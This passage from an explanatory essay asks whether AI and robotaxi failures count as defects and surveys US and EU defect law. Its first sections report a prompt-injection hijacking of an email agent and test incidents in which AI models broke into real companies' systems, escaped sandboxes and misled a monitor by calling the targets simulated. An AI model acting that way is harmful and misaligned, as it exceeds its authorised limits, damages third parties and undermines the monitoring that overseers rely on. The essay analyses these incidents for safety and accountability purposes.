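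The confusion between instructions and data is therefore inherent in current language models, but the harm also depends on how a company uses them. The agent sent the resignation letter because it could both read an email from a stranger and send messages as the user. If a company gives an agent both powers and an attacker hijacks it with new wording, the company cannot reasonably call that an edge case, because, as David C points out, an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways.

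### Break-ins during security tests

Some AI agents have also caused harm without an attacker's instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

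| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized the name |
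| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine after it had made its task impossible and failed to abort it | Part of the exercise |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it called them "isolated" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*) and closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, both by interpreting evidence in whatever way favored continuing (biased reasoning) and by pursuing the task even when that could cause harm (recklessness).

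### The misconfiguration or the model?

There is a good case for blaming the misconfiguration. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, similarly called an earlier OpenAI incident more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. The incidents were also rare. According to TechSpot, the three that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

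The misconfiguration explains how the models got access to the internet, but not what they did with it. To investigate, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. In reruns that started just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. When Anthropic added a line stating clearly that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route.

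A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task made the model stop in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This incident involved no misconfiguration, since the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

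Anthropic then recreated the conditions in a simulation, with a task that Mythos 5 could complete only by exceeding its stated limits. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. It usually caused harm under these conditions, and every copy has that tendency, although an impossible task combined with an unexpected internet connection may be an edge case in the everyday sense. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior. The targets were also simulated, so a model that described them as fake was right.

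Other developers have had similar incidents. An OpenAI test agent broke out of its isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

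One contractor's mistake is no longer enough to explain the incidents, which involved four developers. The developers may all have trained their models to keep trying until they finish a task. But as with models that give the same wrong answer, the tests could also be the common cause, since companies deliberately ask models to attack computers and may fail to isolate them properly. The reports clustered in one summer partly because companies looked harder; Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure.

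### Did better training remove the problem?

Rates of reckless behavior vary widely among Anthropic's models, which suggests that recklessness is not inherent in language models. The table shows results from the recreated security test and from simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
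|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Training probably explains part of the difference, though Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

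In November, Anthropic reported further improvement in Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

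A drop that large within a few months is strong evidence that most of the behavior was not inherent in language models. But it is not evidence that the original incidents were one-offs. If retraining can change how often a model breaks out, the earlier rate was a property of the earlier model, and every copy had that rate until Anthropic replaced the model.

The improvement may also apply to fewer situations than the test results suggest. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks but caused severe harm in a third of the security tests, so a good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about another. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

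Even a rate of 3.1% would mean about 310 breaches in 10,000 similar scenarios, so developers still need other safeguards. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. This monitor, itself a language model, reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

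## What counts as a defect in law?

Anthropic judged its models' break-ins by its own standards, but when a car or an aircraft fails, a regulator or a court has to apply a legal test. The same product can be defective under one test and acceptable under another.

### Counting failures: the *Wheels* case

The US statute on vehicle recalls barely defines "defect". The usual definition comes from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lawyers call the case *Wheels*.

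In the early 1960s, General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with 810,000 three-piece wheels, some of which broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers, and argued that only failures within the manual's weight limits should count as evidence of a defect. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever had caused them.

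The judges rejected both positions and held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes any overloading that GM could reasonably have foreseen, but failures from age and wear do not count.

The government did not have to prove an engineering cause, so the judges did not need to decide whether there was a manufacturing fault, as its investigators suspected and GM disputed. Once the government had shown a significant number of failures in a part meant to last as long as the truck, GM had to prove that unforeseeable abuse was responsible. The judges sent the case back so that GM could try to prove this, because some owners had loaded their trucks far beyond the limits.

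A "significant" number of failures had to be more than trivial, but it did not have to be a large percentage of the wheels. A court should consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. In this case, 160 owners swore to 436 failures, or one for every 1,900 wheels. A statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503, or one in 540. GM never denied that a significant number had failed, so the case does not establish the threshold.

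The share of units that fail is less informative for software than for physical parts. If some wheels are weaker than others, the share that breaks helps show how many are bad. A robotaxi company's cars all run the same release, so the share that fails mostly shows how many have encountered the conditions that trigger the failure.

The "edge case" excuse does not fit easily into this test. GM's possible defense concerned what owners did to their trucks. It would not cover a taxi that hits a man carrying a mirror across a street, because he has not abused the taxi. The taxi company could argue that one collision is not a significant number. It could also cite the judges' remark that manufacturers do not have to design vehicles "that never fail".

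A robotaxi company could also try to narrow the defect. In a footnote, the judges accepted that failures of a part in police cars, which get harder use, might not show a defect in family cars with the same part. The company might likewise argue that its software is defective only on freeways.

### When a few injuries are too many

A recall also requires the defect to pose an unreasonable risk, and a severe danger can meet that test even if injuries are rare. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Carburetors*, GM admitted a defect. Workers had fitted some fuel plugs badly, and a plug that came loose could spill gasoline and start a fire. GM had counted 665 fires, but few of the cars were still on the road, and its analyst predicted no more than three further injuries. The judges said that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries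 was unreasonably large when everyone agreed that more cars would catch fire.

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, had recently reached a similar result in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, which concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs. GM's expert projected one incapacitating injury, and less than a 1% chance of a death, over the remaining life of about 40,000 cars. The judges still held that the risk was unreasonable, because a driver loses control of the car when the part breaks.

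Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part and drew a distinction close to the one between an edge case and a design failure. He wrote that every factory produces some "lemons" and that isolated defects, even in a vital part, are among the ordinary dangers of driving. But if a defect in a vital part is "systematic" in a class of cars, he argued, a court should presume that the risk is unreasonable unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. NHTSA (2016) quoted this passage in its guidance on automated vehicles without mentioning that it came from the dissent.

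That guidance applies the GM cases to software and driverless cars. If nobody knows why a system fails, NHTSA will rely on the system's record of failures, as in *Wheels*. If the cause is known, NHTSA considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road. The guidance is the agency's reading of the cases and is not binding.

Knowing the cause of a failure may matter more for software than it did for wheels. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors* (1988) concerned cars that skidded when their brakes locked. The government had only circumstantial evidence of poor performance, which the judges called a "starkly different situation" from the earlier cases, where there were plenty of broken parts to examine. The government lost. A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane has no broken part either. Its logs can provide evidence instead, but the company holds them.

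### Aircraft of the same type design

Under *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a directive when it finds that an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance has an unsafe condition, and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same ...". A type design is, roughly, the set of drawings and specifications that the FAA has approved. The rule does not require a set number of failures.

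A crack in one engine can therefore be enough, if engineers expect the same crack in other engines of the same type. The rule covers nearly all design failures, as well as some other problems, such as a bad batch of metal. A hose that one worker nicked with a knife would not qualify unless the FAA had reason to expect more nicked hoses.

If the FAA's rule applied to robotaxis, a company that ran the same software release in all its cars could hardly dispute that a software fault in one car was present in the others. It would have to argue that the fault was not unsafe, perhaps because its trigger was so rare.

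A directive also binds whoever operates the aircraft, whereas a car owner can usually ignore a recall letter. The directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use, and an airline that ignores it breaks the law on every flight.

### One bad unit or a bad design

People who sue a manufacturer for an injury rely on product liability law, which in the United States varies by state. Courts generally distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as the car with the nicked hose does. Someone injured by a manufacturing defect can win even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution.

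A design defect is present in every unit, so the court must compare the product with something other than its own design. The Southern District of Florida (2025) set out Florida's two tests in an order in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

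The risk-utility test can depend on how widely the court defines the failure. Suppose a second way of detecting obstacles would have saved the man with the mirror, and would cost $500 a car, or $1.5 million for 3,000 taxis. Over the cars' lifetime, it would prevent five collisions with people behind mirrors, at an average cost of $100,000 each. If the court counts only those collisions, the saving is $500,000, and a jury might decide that the company was reasonable to leave it out. If the court also counts 20 similar collisions it would prevent with tanker trucks and glass-fronted buildings, the saving is $2.5 million, and leaving it out would look much worse.

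The concept of a manufacturing defect is hard to apply to software because every copy normally matches the release exactly. One car can still differ from the rest if its download is corrupted or its camera is badly aligned. It is also unclear what the "intended design" of a trained model is.

If the design is the file the company released, no faithful copy can depart from it. If the design is what the engineers wanted, such as a car that always stops for people, then every mistake is a departure and every copy has a manufacturing defect. A court could also treat the architecture, data and training method as the design and the trained model as their product. Engineers could then retrain the model with ten different random seeds. If nine of the new models recognized the mirror, the released model would resemble one bad unit the company had copied 3,000 times. If none did, the fault would lie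 in the design.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld separated programming bugs, which he would treat as malfunctions, from crashes in which the system works as designed. Because one system drives the whole fleet, he would judge crashes of the second kind by the fleet's overall performance. A manufacturer that had tested the system adequately and warned buyers about the remaining risk would generally not be liable for a single crash of this kind.

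In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Koopman instead compared the "computer driver" with a careful human in the same situation. They argued that if a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, the manufacturer should pay, and the victim should not have to find a fault in the code.

Under Geistfeld's proposal, the edge-case excuse becomes a respectable argument, because a good design can still make an occasional error. But the man with the broken wrist could go without compensation because the company's cars had driven safely around other people. Widen and Koopman's proposal would spare him the cost of analyzing a neural network, but it might not help him if a careful human could also have missed a mirror at dusk. A finding of negligence in one crash also would not show whether the failure will recur.

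The cost of expert evidence is an obstacle to proving a defect. In January, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a malfunctioning Tesla touchscreen had caused a crash, because the driver had offered no expert testimony, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Some states make proof easier by letting a jury infer a defect from a malfunction in normal use. A Florida appeals court preserved that state's presumption when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford in a case about an exploding Mustang, according to Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*.

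### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, with good reason. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that the instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, including one on that drive. But a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver put the car in park and started driving again, so the repeated strikeouts also suggest that Tesla's safeguard was weak.

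The judge dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim before trial, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let the design claim proceed. The plaintiffs proposed three alternative designs: software that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera that checked whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They pointed out that Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to certain roads. Tesla replied that Autopilot matched the state of the art in 2019 and that no car of that time would have stopped.

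In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

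Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also supported Tesla, arguing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that the three alternatives were not standard in 2019 and that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features.

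The brief's best technical point is that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms. That objection does not apply to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. Cadillac's system shows that such a restriction was possible, though not that it was common or would have made McGee pay attention.

The plaintiffs did not have to show that the failure was frequent. They needed only one crash and experts who could explain what Tesla might have done differently. But the verdict applied only to this case and did not require Tesla to change any other car. Another jury can reach a different conclusion about the same system. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame.

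### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The directive uses a single definition of a defect instead of the American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs in a car or in the cloud. The main exception is open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is a harder case than a robotaxi because, under the directive's preamble, information itself is not a product.

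Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It can no longer do so if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A robotaxi company that introduces a fault in a software update is therefore responsible for it, even if the original software had no defect.

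The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
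- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Showing that the company itself had never encountered the problem is not enough.

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if devices in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the series as defective. The patient does not have to prove that their own device is faulty. Cars that run the same software release are even more alike than the devices in such a series. But the ruling relied on the especially high level of safety that patients can expect from an implant, so it may not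 extend to driverless taxis.

### The mirror under four tests

Suppose that the mirror collision is still the fleet's only one. The company's engineers have replayed it and confirmed that the software mistakes reflections for open road. A competitor's taxis already have the $500 detector. The table also includes the car with the nicked brake hose for comparison. Suppose, too, that both cars went on sale in Europe in 2027 and that the FAA's rule for aircraft applied to taxis too.

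| Test | Taxi that hits the mirror | Car with the nicked hose |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Probably a defect, because engineers know the cause; one failure alone would probably not be enough | Probably no recall |
| FAA airworthiness rule | A directive for all 3,000 taxis | No directive, unless other hoses are likely to have cuts |
| US product liability | No manufacturing defect; a design defect if the detector was worth its cost | A manufacturing defect |
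| EU directive | Probably defective | Defective |

The regulators would act on the mirror and probably ignore the hose, because they want to prevent future accidents. The hose would be the easier case in an American court, because the car plainly differs from what its maker intended. So a company that proves a failure was a one-off may avoid a recall but still have to compensate the victim.

Whether the mirror case counts as a defect under US vehicle safety law also depends on what the engineers have found out. Before the replay, NHTSA would have had one collision with no known cause, which is weak evidence under *Wheels*. After it, the agency could treat all 3,000 taxis as defective, although the taxis had not changed. A company might therefore be tempted not to investigate too closely. The duty to report defects it should have known about limits that temptation, but only if a regulator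 can show what a proper investigation would have found.

### Do over-the-air recalls help?

GM was still fighting the *Wheels* case in 1975, seven years after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident to the government. Replacing parts is expensive, so GM had a financial reason to resist. A manufacturer that can send out a software update has less to lose by admitting a defect. Waymo decided on a recall within four days of the flooded-road incident.

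Updates also reach more cars, because a robotaxi company can update every car it owns. The *Wheels* opinion cites figures from the early 1970s in which 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair. Only 7.6% did in one case where GM refused to pay.

But a manufacturer that repairs a defect quickly may still be slow to acknowledge it. Waymo filed its school-bus recall about three weeks after it had finished the repair, and NHTSA had already asked whether it planned one. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicle lights, without filing a recall. The next month, NHTSA wrote to ask why. A manufacturer that can repair cars remotely may be able to remove a defect without ever calling it one, which leaves outsiders with no recall to check the repair against.

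The law may also encourage narrow repairs. The manufacturer usually writes the description of the defect and has to remedy only what it describes. If fixing the underlying weakness would require new sensors, a company has a strong reason to describe a fault that software can fix. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough, the same general weakness that the *Benavides* plaintiffs alleged. Tesla added alerts and checks through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the update had continued to crash. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

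These cases suggest that over-the-air updates speed up repairs more reliably than they speed up admissions of defects. But the cases come from only two companies, both of which attract unusual scrutiny. To test the idea, researchers could compare software recalls with hardware recalls of similar severity. They could measure the time from the first known incident to the recall filing, and count how often the manufacturer later recalled the same cars for the same kind of failure. The comparison would miss updates that companies never reported as recalls, unless NHTSA obtained the companies' full release histories.

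Rules of evidence may also affect what companies admit. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. Under the EU directive, a recall is one of the factors a court considers in deciding whether a product was defective. If a company sells the same software in both markets, describing the defect broadly in an American recall notice could therefore help European plaintiffs.
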